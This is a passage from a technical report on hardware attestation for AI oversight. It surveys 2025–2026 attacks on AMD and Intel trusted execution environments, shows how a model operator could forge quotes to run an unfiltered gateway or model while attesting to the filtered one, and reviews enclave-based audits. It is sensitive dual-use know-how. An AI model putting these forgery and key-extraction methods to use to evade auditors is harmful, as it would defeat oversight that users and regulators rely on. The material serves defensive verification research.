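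Updating the microcode fixes the flaw, but outsiders also need evidence that the update was made. MiTAC Computing, a server maker that republishes AMD's notices, says some platforms also need new SEV firmware. It adds that the operator must update the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and reboot before a guest can verify the fix.

Four attacks published in 2026 target AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between the parts of the chip. AMD's security processor uses this network to set up the table that records who owns each memory page. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the researchers who discovered this type of attack, explains that the BIOS and hypervisor can configure parts of the network, even though AMD treats both as hostile in its threat model. The host can therefore misroute the security processor's data or make the processor read outdated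 data.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Result | Chips confirmed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (April) | Host, with administrator rights | Reads and changes guest memory, forges quotes | Zen 5 | Firmware for Zen 3 to Zen 5, from November 2025 |
| BreakFAST (May) | Hypervisor | Forges quotes, switches on debugging | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD firmware packages |
| Staleus (August) | Hypervisor | Reads and changes guest memory, forges attestation data | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD has issued an advisory |
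| Mior (November) | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device such as a graphics card | Reads and changes guest memory, forges quotes | One Zen 5 chip | SEV firmware dated August, platform firmware due in December |

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde write in the abstract of *FABRICKED* that a software adversary can "mislead the secure co-processor to falsely initialize the system". Uko notes in Tom's Hardware that AMD's fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 suggest the flaw extends beyond the Zen 5 chips tested. The Mior team likewise thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable but could not test them. *BreakFAST* and *Staleus* report success rates of 100%.

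*Mior* (2026) also describes forged but valid attestation reports. In one test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious machine. The security processor then signed reports that described the malicious machine as the harmless one. An operator could use this method to run a gateway without filters and present a report for the filtered version. The method would work best for an AI company with its own servers, because a company that rents servers normally doesn't control the BIOS or hypervisor.

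These attacks make a genuine chip sign a false statement, and the attacker does not need the chip's signing key. An update can therefore restore trust, provided the verifier can tell updated machines from vulnerable ones.

### Why AMD ties its keys to firmware versions

In AMD's earlier SEV technology, each chip had one fixed attestation key, and the firmware version was just a number in the signed report. In 2019, researchers showed that an attacker could reinstall old, flawed firmware, extract the key, and sign reports with any version number. Updating the firmware did not help because the key stayed the same.

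SEV-SNP replaced this with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which changes with the firmware version. The manufacturer stores a secret root seed in fuses on the chip, and the chip's built-in start-up code hashes the seed repeatedly before passing the result to the firmware. If S₂₅₅ is the root seed, the chain for one firmware component is:

S₂₅₄ = Hash(S₂₅₅), S₂₅₃ = Hash(S₂₅₄), … S₃ = Hash(S₄)

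Firmware version 4 receives a value derived from S₄, which takes 251 hashes to reach, and version 3 receives a value derived from S₃. Version 4 can compute the older value with one more hash, which lets a machine attest as an older version when necessary, but version 3 cannot compute the newer value without reversing the hash function. The actual design repeats this for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode.

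An attacker who takes over version 3 can forge quotes from version 3 or earlier, but a verifier that requires version 4 will reject them. This protection works only while the root seed stays secret, since anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every version.

### Extracting the root seed on EPYC Milan

In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting that seed from Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. Earlier researchers had needed physical access. The attacker needs full control of the host, including the ability to replace the server's stored firmware.

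The researchers combined two flaws. The first, MilanLaunchy, is in how Milan checks encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covers the encrypted file but not the decrypted program, so an attacker who interferes with decryption can make the security processor run different code. The second, BadFuse, concerns the fuses that hold the root seed. The hardware stops later firmware from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, which let the researchers recover the seed. They could then forge quotes for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released.

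AMD addressed the first flaw in 2021 when it stopped distributing encrypted firmware for these chips and raised the version number. Shen and Qin agree that this blocked MilanLaunchy when used alone, because old firmware could produce only old keys. But the flaw is in start-up code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and Milan lets an operator reinstall the old bootloader. An operator can therefore return to the vulnerable firmware, use BadFuse to extract the seed, and reinstall the latest version.

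Updating the machine afterwards gives it a new signing key, but the operator can compute that key from the stolen seed. The stolen seed also defeats the certificate check that Meta added after its audit, because the operator can forge a signature that matches the Milan chip's certificate for any version. The verifier therefore cannot distinguish a genuine, fully updated Milan server from a program that has the server's seed.

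The researchers carried out the attack only on Milan processors (the EPYC 7413). They also examined firmware samples for Zen 4 and Zen 5, which include a signed hash of the decrypted program. Checking this hash blocks MilanLaunchy, but the researchers did not establish whether the fuses on those chips have the same write-protection gap. If they do, another way of running code on the security processor might expose their seeds too. AMD (2026) acknowledges that one of the BreakFAST flaws could allow code to run on that processor, although nobody has reported extracting a root seed from Zen 4 or Zen 5 this way.

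AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021, and says it does not work on modern firmware. The brief does not mention BadFuse. In a private reply that Shen and Qin include in their paper, AMD said its internal expert did not think BadFuse required action, because an attacker would first have to exploit MilanLaunchy.

This reply seems inadequate for SEV-SNP. A hostile operator chooses which firmware to install, so a safe latest version doesn't help if the operator can reinstall an old one. AMD introduced version-specific keys so that compromised old firmware could not undermine newer versions. Asad and colleagues are right that the hash chain remains sound and that AMD patched the first flaw, but a chip whose seed has leaked still can't be trusted.

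Shen and Qin's suggested remedies include write-protecting the fuses and turning on error checks that Milan has but does not use for the seed. Another option is to derive keys from the firmware's contents as well as its version, so that altered firmware gets a different key. This would remove the ability to attest as an older version.

### What an operator can do with a stolen attestation key

An operator with the root seed from one Milan server could forge a quote on an ordinary computer, using the strict gateway's measurement and any public key. A user's device would then connect to the unfiltered gateway without detecting the substitution. Binding the quote to the connection, as in the attested TLS designs, would not prevent this because the operator could put the correct binding value in the forged quote.

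The operator could also use the forged quote to get more secrets. A key broker would treat the false machine as genuine and might give it the log-signing key or the decryption key for a licensed model. The operator could then sign invented log entries or run the model without filters, which is attack C. Stealing a user's prompt harms that user but gives the operator no such power.

Each chip has its own seed, so the operator can imitate only chips whose seeds it has extracted. But one chip may be enough, since many fake servers could present that chip's identity unless the verifier checks how many machines use it. An AI company that rents its servers could still buy a Milan machine and extract its seed.

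*Proof of Cloud* offers a partial defence by requiring a second signature from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies. An operator with a stolen processor key would then also need evidence from the provider's hardware. The prototype works only with Intel TDX, partly because AMD's quotes lack run-time registers to match against the second chip's records.

### Patching and recovery

TCB recovery means restoring trust after a flaw in the hardware or firmware. The operator installs the fix, the machine gets a key or certificate for the new version, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. On Intel TDX, the key that certifies a machine's attestation key depends on the firmware version.

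AMD's quotes contain several firmware version numbers. The current version describes what the machine is running, and the reported version determines the signing key. After an update, the reported version can lag behind the current one while AMD makes new certificates available. Since the signing key confirms only the reported version, a verifier should check that version against its required minimum. The committed version is the oldest firmware to which the machine can officially be rolled back. Newer quotes also list which fixes were active when the guest started and when it requested the quote.

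Minimum versions differ by chip and by flaw. For StackWarp, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* specifies hexadecimal microcode versions of DE or later for a standard Milan chip and 56 or later for a standard Genoa chip. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) requires SEV firmware 1C on Genoa and 1D on Milan, where an indicator must also show that the fix is active. A verifier that checks only the microcode version or only the SEV firmware version could accept a machine vulnerable to the other attack.

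| Flaw | Reported to AMD | First fix | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-56161 | September 2024 | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| StackWarp | – | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Mior | – | August 2026 | November 2026 |

Google withheld full details of the microcode flaw for another month so that organisations could update (TechPowerUp, 2025). A fix can also take months to reach every machine. AMD released standalone microcode for StackWarp in July 2025, but the full firmware package for Genoa followed five months later. For Mior, AMD planned to deliver platform firmware a month after the attack became public.

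The verifier decides how long to accept old versions. If it raises the minimum version immediately, it may reject honestly run machines that have no update available, and the service may stop. If it waits, an operator can keep exploiting a published flaw while passing attestation. For the gateway, an auditor could set an update deadline in advance and issue only short-lived log-signing keys until then. Emergency exceptions, like changes that loosen the rules, should need more than the AI company's approval.

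Installing the fix does not protect secrets that have already leaked. After a flaw like StackWarp, the auditor should replace the log-signing key and treat entries signed during the vulnerable period with caution. If the model's decryption key leaked, the owner should encrypt future versions with a new key.

AMD also publishes a list of revoked certificates that verifiers should reject. This works well if someone discovers that a chip's key has leaked, but an operator who has secretly extracted a seed has no reason to report it. On Milan, AMD would have to revoke every certificate for that chip, because an operator whose certificate for one version was revoked could use the key for another.

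Because nobody can tell which Milan seeds have leaked, an auditor who distrusts the operator should probably reject all Milan chips. AMD uses a separate intermediate certificate for each processor family, so a verifier can do this without rejecting Genoa or Turin. Rejecting Milan would mainly burden operators with older servers.

### Does the number of published flaws show a maturing field?

Defenders of confidential computing can argue that published flaws are a sign of progress, because researchers find weaknesses and vendors fix them. Good evidence supports this. AMD responded to ciphertext attacks and false interrupts with hardware features that block the general methods as well as the published examples. Vendors also find serious problems through their own reviews. AMD (2026) disclosed flaws found in internal and outside audits, including one in a debugging interface with a severity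 score of 8.7. Google and Intel's joint review of TDX had a similar result.

The attacks on AMD's internal network are harder to reconcile with this argument. Four flaws appeared within eight months, and all exploited the host's ability to interfere with the security processor's access to memory or other parts of the chip. Mior is unrelated to the fix for Fabricked and also worked on earlier firmware. Skyfall exploited gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of attacks. The researchers argue in their overview that the network's configuration is too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale, and that chip makers need to redesign it.

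AMD's recent record in this area looks worse than Intel's or Arm's, but this does not prove that Intel's and Arm's chips are safer, because the number of published flaws depends partly on how many people are looking and where. *Staleus* does not apply to Intel TDX or Arm CCA because they don't rely on a separate security processor in the same way. However, *BreakFAST* says that nobody has fully studied whether Intel's and Arm's internal networks have comparable weaknesses.

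It would be better evidence of maturity if vendors eliminated whole classes of attack and old chips could recover when new flaws appear. AMD has made progress toward eliminating attacks that exploit interrupts and visible ciphertext, but not yet those that exploit its chips' internal network. Its Milan chips can't fully recover, because no firmware update can restore confidence in their root seed.

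An auditor can plan for further breaks by requiring two different vendors' chips. For example, an AMD enclave and an Intel enclave could each check a request and sign the log entry, and the auditor would reject entries without both signatures. An operator with a stolen AMD seed could forge one signature but would need a working attack on the Intel enclave to forge the other. Both enclaves would have to run the policy check independently, because otherwise the second would only approve the first one's false result. Using two enclaves would also cost more and slow the service.

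## Physical attacks and forged attestation

Requiring an AMD enclave and an Intel enclave to agree helps less if both machines are in the operator's own server room. Someone who can open a server can attach equipment to the wiring between the processor and its memory, where the processor's access checks do not apply. An AI company that hosts its own service can do this at any time.

In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks of this kind, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use cheap equipment and can expose Intel's attestation keys to an attacker.

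### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Intel's server TEEs, like AMD's, turn the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. This encryption is called deterministic, because the result depends only on three inputs:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

Suppose the gateway stores its verdict on each request in memory. The values below are invented. The last column shows a design that also mixes a fresh number into every write.

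| Write | Address | Verdict | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a fresh number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | allow | 8c41 | 5b90 |
| 2 | 100 | refuse | d07e | 27b9 |
| 3 | 100 | allow | 8c41 | f563 |
| 4 | 200 | allow | 39aa | 6e12 |

Someone watching the memory wiring sees the ciphertext 8c41 at the first and third writes and knows that the gateway reached the same verdict both times. If they sent the first request themselves and got an answer, they also know that the third request was allowed. When data can take only a few values, an observer can build a dictionary that maps ciphertext back to data. Intel describes WireTap this way.

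An attacker who can also write to memory could put 8c41 back at address 100 after the second request, and the gateway would read "allow" where it had written "refuse". SEV-SNP's table of page owners does not prevent this, because it governs only writes that pass through the processor. Intel's authentication codes detect a made-up ciphertext, but they would not detect an old block restored together with its old code, because the two still match.

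Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers resisted these attacks. According to *TEE Anchor*, their encryption varied with every write, and Intel discontinued them partly for performance reasons. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up integrity and replay protection in the server design as it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Varying the encryption requires a fresh number for every write, and the processor has to store these numbers in memory and protect them from replay. The old limit would have been enough for a small policy engine and its rules, but not for a confidential virtual machine that serves a large model.

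### Three attacks compared

Attacks on the memory bus predate 2025. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed in 2020 that an observer could learn about an enclave's secrets from the memory addresses it used, which travel unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an equipment cost of about $170,000, compared with under $1,000 for TEE.fail. Before TEE.fail, companies that relied on TEEs could therefore argue that only a well-funded laboratory would try such an attack.

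| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Technologies | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Third-generation Intel Xeon; AMD server chips | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon; AMD Zen 5 |
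| Equipment | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Effect on memory | Reads | Reads and changes | Reads |
| What the attacker gets | SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory, which can expose SGX attestation keys | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD guest |

The cost figures for the first two attacks come from The Hacker News (2025). Intel lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail, which is more processors than the researchers tested.

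Battering RAM is the most direct threat to a running policy engine because it can change protected data. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves* (2025) reports that an attacker could use it to insert a backdoor into protected software. The launch measurement would stay correct because the change comes after launch. Shen and Qin add that the attack evades servers' start-up check for two addresses that lead to the same memory.

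WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory, but a key stolen this way lets the attacker replace the gateway. SGX and TDX both depend on a single Intel enclave that certifies the keys used to sign quotes. With that enclave's key, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own signing keys and sign quotes containing any measurement they chose. They took the key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest status, so a verifier that checks firmware versions would have accepted the forgeries.

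On AMD's Zen 5, the researchers extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but not a device attached to the memory wiring. The researchers did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The gateway's operator could still use this method to steal the log-signing key or the private key for the gateway's connections. The connection key is what an attacker needs for a relay attack on most attested TLS designs.

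These attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, lists times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. A report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) lists three minutes for TEE.fail and notes that the attacker must also control the host's operating system. An operator already has that control, so the requirement would stop intruders more often than operators.

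Better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not be enough, because attackers can steal keys directly from other enclaves. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its contracts' data private. They read one node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without needing a forged quote. An attacker could steal the decryption key for a licensed model's weights from a gateway's enclave in the same way.

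### A genuine GPU report for an unprotected GPU

TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, although the researchers did not extract an NVIDIA key. The GPU's report is useful only alongside a CPU quote, which assures the verifier that approved software controls the GPU.

An attacker who can forge the CPU quote can defeat this assurance. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as if it came from their own. They tried this on a programming notebook host and a chat interface for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers under Intel TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran without TEE protection.

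An operator could deceive the gateway's users in the same way, with an unfiltered model on an ordinary server.

Tying each GPU report to one computer would stop attackers from using a report from another computer's GPU. But because the GPU does not check the virtual machine, an attacker could presumably still attach a real GPU in confidential mode to a false virtual machine, which would then hold the keys to everything sent to the GPU.

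### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that they do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and does not protect integrity or prevent replay. It noted that it had published these limits in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps that position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report no such statement from NVIDIA.

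Vendors' documents explicitly exclude physical attacks. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is wrong about the documents, but it seems a fair description of what many buyers thought they were getting. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator, while the vendors rely on the operator for physical security.

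The vendors' reply is reasonable for customers of a large public cloud. The Ritual author describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. Tampering with a live server there would involve several people, any of whom might report it. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider caught attacking its customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

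The reply does not help an auditor of an AI company that hosts its own systems, because the company employs both the guards and the technicians who replace faulty memory. The economic argument is also weaker, because the company may have a strong interest in hiding that its filters were off. It could still bypass the policy cheaply with an attack the vendor calls out of scope, and the attestation quote would give the auditor no evidence that it hadn't.

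An attestation quote shows which code a chip started but not where the chip is, so a cloud customer cannot use it to prove that its code runs in a guarded data centre. The Ritual author notes that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines and boot it at home, and that the resulting TDX quote looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. An AI company could therefore claim to rent protected servers while answering users from a machine in its own laboratory.

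### How far one stolen key reaches

Many verifiers accept an attestation quote from any genuine, up-to-date Intel chip. Their security therefore depends on the least protected of these chips, because an attacker who steals one chip's key can forge quotes for any number of fake machines, as with a stolen AMD Milan seed.

To see how much the number of accepted chips matters, suppose each chip has the same small, independent probability p that somebody has stolen its key. The probability that at least one of N accepted chips is compromised is:

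1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose one chip in 100,000 has been compromised, a figure invented for illustration. A verifier that accepts a million chips is almost certain to accept a compromised one, since about ten of them would be compromised. If a verifier accepts only 200 named chips, the chance that any of them is compromised is about 0.2%. This calculation covers only chips compromised by outsiders. If the operator of those 200 machines wants to cheat, it can choose one and open it.

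Revoking a stolen key limits the damage once someone knows about the theft. The TEE.fail researchers ran a public bot that produced fake quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its list of revoked certificates and asked verifiers to fetch the version issued after 9 November, 12 days after the attack became public. A verifier that kept an older copy would still accept the fakes, as did the sample checking tool distributed with the bot.

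Firmware updates do not fix the vulnerability either. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change how the memory encryption works, so an operator could update a machine, receive a new key and steal that one as well.

### Accepting only listed machines

According to the Ritual survey, every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run a node or began to do so afterwards. Networks commonly do this with a list of individual processors, each identified by a number unique to the chip.

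*TEE Anchor* turns such a list into certificates. The organisation that manages a machine reads the chip's identifier from evidence signed by the vendor and issues a certificate containing it. The design uses the chip's identifier because attestation keys change with every update. A verifier first performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the vendor's evidence matches the one in the certificate. This check catches a quote forged with a stolen key, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, and that chip is not on the list. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware.

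Several similar schemes differ in who vouches for the machine. AMD offers registered cloud providers a signing key, the VLEK, that replaces the chip's own key. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a given Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of the same name, keeps a shared registry.

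| Scheme | Who vouches | Hardware | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Mainly for cloud providers |
| Intel POE | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | Tools still arriving in 2026 |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | A prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Depends on the members' checks | Witnesses must visit machines |

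Adoption is uneven. When the Ritual author compared providers, Azure and AWS signed statements covering where a confidential workload runs. Google did not do this for ordinary TDX virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on it. The Alliance was running only its first level, in which people confirm in person that a provider controls a machine. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers POE needs.

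If a self-hosting company signs a list certifying its own machines, an auditor learns only that the company owns them. Like Meta's published list of approved hosts, this list would expose unlisted machines but not tampering with listed ones. An auditor would therefore have to inspect the machines and sign the list, or at least co-sign it with the company.

### Tying a virtual machine to a data centre

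The second signature that *Proof of Cloud* requires comes from a TPM certified by the cloud provider. The stronger version of the design is for customers who rent a whole server and install their own hypervisor:

1. As the server starts, Intel's start-up protection measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM's signing key works only while those measurements match the approved ones.
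3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its CPU quote.
4. The verifier checks the quote, the TPM evidence and the provider's certificate, and compares the measurements that appear in both.

If an attacker runs the virtual machine in a basement and forwards TPM requests to a real data centre, the keys or measurements will not match. In the weaker version, the provider runs both the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the result depends more on the provider's conduct. Rezabek and his co-authors proved that accepted evidence must come from a single machine if their assumptions hold.

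Those assumptions are substantial: the provider must certify only TPMs in its own buildings and must not tamper with the servers. The attacker is also assumed to be unable to forge hardware signatures, even with control of all the host's software, and TEE.fail broke that assumption for Intel. A company with a stolen Intel key could perhaps rent a real server from the provider, collect its TPM evidence, and write a forged CPU quote to match. To rule this out, the verifier should also check that the processor named in the quote is on the provider's list. The forged quote would then fail, because the stolen key belongs to a chip the company bought elsewhere.

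The paper puts the total delay at about 0.6 seconds, based on 0.3 seconds for the virtual TPM, 0.05 for a TDX quote on Google Cloud and 0.2 for the comparison. The rented-server version looks slower. A physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and a TDX quote on a local server took 1.1, so with the same 0.2 for the comparison, the total would be about 1.85 seconds if the steps ran one after another. Either delay is tolerable once per connection, but both are far longer than *TEE Anchor*'s few milliseconds. The TPM also has its own weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* cites TPM-Fail, an earlier attack on TPM attestation that didn't require physical access.

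Proof of Cloud is useful when an AI company rents its servers, because the provider is a third party with little to gain from switching off the company's filters. It adds almost nothing when the company owns the data centre.

### Seals, inspections and new chips

*Proof of Cloud* suggests that a trusted authority could vouch for machines on a company's own premises using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. It compares this to Apple's checks on the hardware of its private AI service. The idea fits self-hosting, but it is demanding because the attacks are fast. An inspector who visits every six months cannot rule out a 15-minute intervention between visits unless a seal or camera would have recorded it. Software on the server is no substitute for a seal or camera, since WireTap is, according to Slashdot, invisible throughout the attack.

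If the company extracts a key before the auditor seals the server, the seal protects a machine that is already compromised. Intel's SGX factory reset gives a platform a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. After sealing the server, the auditor could watch the company reset it and then list only the new identity. Repairs need the same care, because replacing a memory module means opening the enclosure.

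Memory encryption with a fresh number for every write and full replay protection would defeat both the dictionary and the restored verdict in the example above. *TEE Anchor* judged in September 2026 that waiting for such hardware was not realistic, and Chuang and colleagues say that scaling this encryption to server memory needs more research. Intel recommends the integrity mode on its newer Xeons against attacks like Battering RAM, but the mode does not stop an attacker who only reads memory, and the same processors appear on Intel's list for TEE.fail.

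Until the hardware changes, an auditor can limit what an attacker gains by compromising any one server room. The Ritual author observes that integrity improves when several operators run the same work, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. Secrecy gets worse, because a secret can be stolen from any operator that holds it. The gateway's second policy check could therefore run in a building the AI company does not control, although this would expose users' prompts to physical attack in two places instead of one.

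## Audits run inside an enclave

A second policy check in somebody else's building has to handle every request the gateway receives, whereas an audit ends after a few hours or days. This makes it easier for an AI company and an auditor to agree on a neutral place to run the audit. But the company doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable property, and the auditor doesn't want to share its test questions, because the company might train its next model on them and get a better score without making the model any safer. Users who read a published score also can't tell whether the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

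*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. An enclave can help prevent such leaks because each party to an audit can send its secrets to a program that both have checked, instead of to the other party.

### From a sealed test to a served model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that covers both the audit and the later service. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions.

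1. A fresh enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair, and publishes a quote containing the public key.
2. The company checks the quote, encrypts the model so that only the enclave can read it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test.
3. The enclave runs the test against the model in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements.
4. The test produces a single overall result, such as a score.
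5. The hardware signs a statement that links the model's hash, the test's hash and the result. The enclave publishes this statement in a transparency log and shuts down.
6. The company later loads the model into a serving enclave, which has downloaded the audit statement and included it in its own quote. This enclave hashes the model and stops if the hash is not the audited one.
7. The user receives each answer with a signed statement that identifies the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

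If the company fine-tunes the model after the audit, the model's hash changes and the enclave will not serve it under the old score. The statement the user receives is like the per-response proof that a guardrail ran, but it refers to an earlier test. A user who gets a harmful answer can show it to the regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

In step 5 of the paper's pseudocode, the signed data contains the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, although according to the text the signed statement covers all three. If someone built the system exactly as printed, whoever controlled its network connection could publish a false score beside a genuine signature. Adding the result to the signed data would fix this.

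### Speed, cost and compressed models

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an AWS Nitro Enclave with four processor cores and no GPU. To save memory, they quantised the model, storing each weight in about four bits instead of 16. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 8 cores | L40S GPU, 16-bit model |
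|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Most of this difference comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary server with the same number of cores. The enclave cost more than twice as much as that server because it needed a larger machine.

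The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure compares the ordinary four-core server with the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much:

5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to about five times. The overhead could be much lower, judging by the tests of confidential GPUs described earlier.

If the full model doesn't fit in the enclave, the company can audit a quantised version instead. A separate enclave makes the quantised copy and signs a statement linking the copy's hash to the original's. The company can then serve the full model and present the quantised model's score as an approximation.

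Schnabl and colleagues tested this approximation outside the enclave. Among valid answers, MMLU accuracy was 57.5% with 8-bit weights and 56.2% with 4-bit weights. The 2-bit model did worse, mostly because it gave more invalid answers. On ToxicChat, the 2-, 4- and 8-bit models produced 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. They suggest that quantisation may have little effect on toxicity, but the test was too small to establish this. With 500 prompts and a toxicity rate of 2.4%, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way. An auditor looking for rare, serious failures should test the version that users will get.

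### A test with secrets on both sides

Llama's weights and these three benchmarks are public, so the prototype had no real secrets to protect. Neither did an earlier trial by the non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that GPT-2, an open model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and that the test consisted of five rows of a biology dataset.

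In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Two organisations tested the model on NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Google Cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

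Each party normally has to read all the code that will handle its secrets, but the code for running a model or scoring a test may also be secret. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays, that cannot send data over the network. The list does not control what goes into the agreed output, so a dishonest tester might still hide information about the weights in the last digits of a score. To limit this, the parties should also agree to round the score.

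The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker do not work together against a user. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues say a provider that physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, but attacks on memory wiring in 2025 showed that it sometimes can. The testers therefore relied on Google's data-centre controls to keep their questions from Google. Using another company's cloud would have protected the questions better, but Google would have had to trust a competitor with its weights.

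The paper also puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA, although the independent H100 tests described earlier found larger losses.

### Chaining several confidential steps

In practice, an audit may involve several organisations, with one supplying the training data, another the model and a third the test. *Cove*, a framework published in 2026, is intended to remove the need to design a new protocol for every combination of parties and secrets. It treats each confidential computation as a building block whose signed output can become the input to the next.

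The example below uses invented hashes.

| Step | Signed inputs | Signed output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base model 71c0, dataset e85b | Model 4d2a |
| Benchmark | Model 4d2a, test 9f13 | Score of 97% |
| Service | Model 4d2a, prompt 06be | Answer c377 |

A user can trace an answer from model 4d2a back to the model's benchmark score and training data without seeing the weights, the test or the dataset. If the company fine-tunes the model again after the benchmark, the served model has a new hash and the chain breaks. The user also has to check the enclave's measurement at every step, because an enclave running code that misreports its results could sign a false link.

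*Cove* describes three uses: serving a model with proof of its tested capabilities, running confidential benchmarks, and letting two parties verify each other's capabilities. Its open-source prototype demonstrates the benchmark workflow on Intel TDX with dstack. The TEE.fail researchers got applications built with dstack to accept forged Intel quotes. Someone who can forge a quote for one step can insert a false step into the chain of attested steps.

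Parties that share an enclave also need rules for what happens inside it. Cocos AI's platform uses a manifest that lists the datasets and algorithms in a joint computation. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) argues that the manifest does not control how data moves between these components, so two of them together could leak a third party's data. The paper's design adds verifiable rules for how the components may interact and what they may release.

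### Certifying one claim at a time

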